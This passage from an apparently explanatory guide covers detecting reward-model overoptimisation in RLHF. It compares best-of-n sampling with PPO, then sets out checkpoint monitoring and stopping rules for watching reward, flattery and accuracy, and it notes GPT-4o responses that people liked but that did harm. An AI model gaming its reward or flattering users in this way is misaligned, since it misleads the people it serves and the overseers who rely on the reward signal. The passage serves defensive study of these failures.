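The divergence is also a poor way to match the two methods. Frick and colleagues consider sampling 32 responses about equal to PPO in divergence. But Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning diverges much further to reach the same reward, and they advise against comparing methods this way. The relationship between proxy and true reward was more similar across the two methods, so the gain in reward is a better guide. If scores follow a normal distribution and a full run would raise the average by 4 standard deviations, best-of-64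 would produce a little over half of that gain, and matching it would take around 20,000 responses per prompt.

### A short trial run, and when to stop it

The next step is to train the policy briefly and rank its outputs. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking a repair with either best-of-n or a short training run. The invented team has just repaired its reward model, so it should do two short runs from the same starting policy with the same KL penalty, one against the old reward model and one against the repaired model. Any difference between the two resulting policies comes from the repair. Lamparth and colleagues also recommend repeating the test with a starting policy from a different model family, because a repair that works with one starting policy can fail with another.

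The team saves a checkpoint of the policy at regular intervals, say five times per run. At each checkpoint, it measures the average reward, length, expressed confidence and flattery on a few thousand responses, which requires no annotators. It also asks the policy questions with known answers. By the earlier formula for comparing two rates, about 230 open-ended questions per policy would give a 90% chance of detecting a fall from 56% to 41%. Annotators then compare the checkpoint's responses with the previous checkpoint's on 60 prompts.

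The team should write down its stopping rules before the run starts:

| Reward | Human preference | Accuracy and watched features | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Favours the new checkpoint | Steady | Continues |
| Rises | Favours the new checkpoint | One gets clearly worse | Pauses while experts read the responses |
| Rises | No longer favours the new checkpoint | Any result | Stops and returns to the last good checkpoint |
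| Doesn't rise | Any result | Any result | Checks the training set-up |

The second row is there for cases like GPT-4o, where people liked the responses that did harm.

Ranking only 60 pairs can also cause a false alarm. If people really prefer the new checkpoint 60% of the time, there is about a 7% chance that it wins 30 or fewer of the 60 comparisons. Over five such checkpoints, the chance of at least one such result is about 30%. The team should pause at the first bad result, rank another 60 pairs on new prompts, and abandon the run only if the second batch gives the same result.

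Stopping early has limited drawbacks. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it had about the same effect on true reward as a KL penalty, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. After stopping, the team can collect rankings of the policy's current responses, retrain the reward model on them and continue. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that covering the same distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model each time, adds b·d·log k to the final true reward. A few hundred rankings are enough to show that the policy has gone too far, but probably not to retrain the reward model, because Gao and colleagues' reward models barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

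A short run covers only early training, so a feature that is still rare when the run ends may become dominant later. The team should therefore apply the same checks and stopping rules throughout the full run, with new prompts at each checkpoint.
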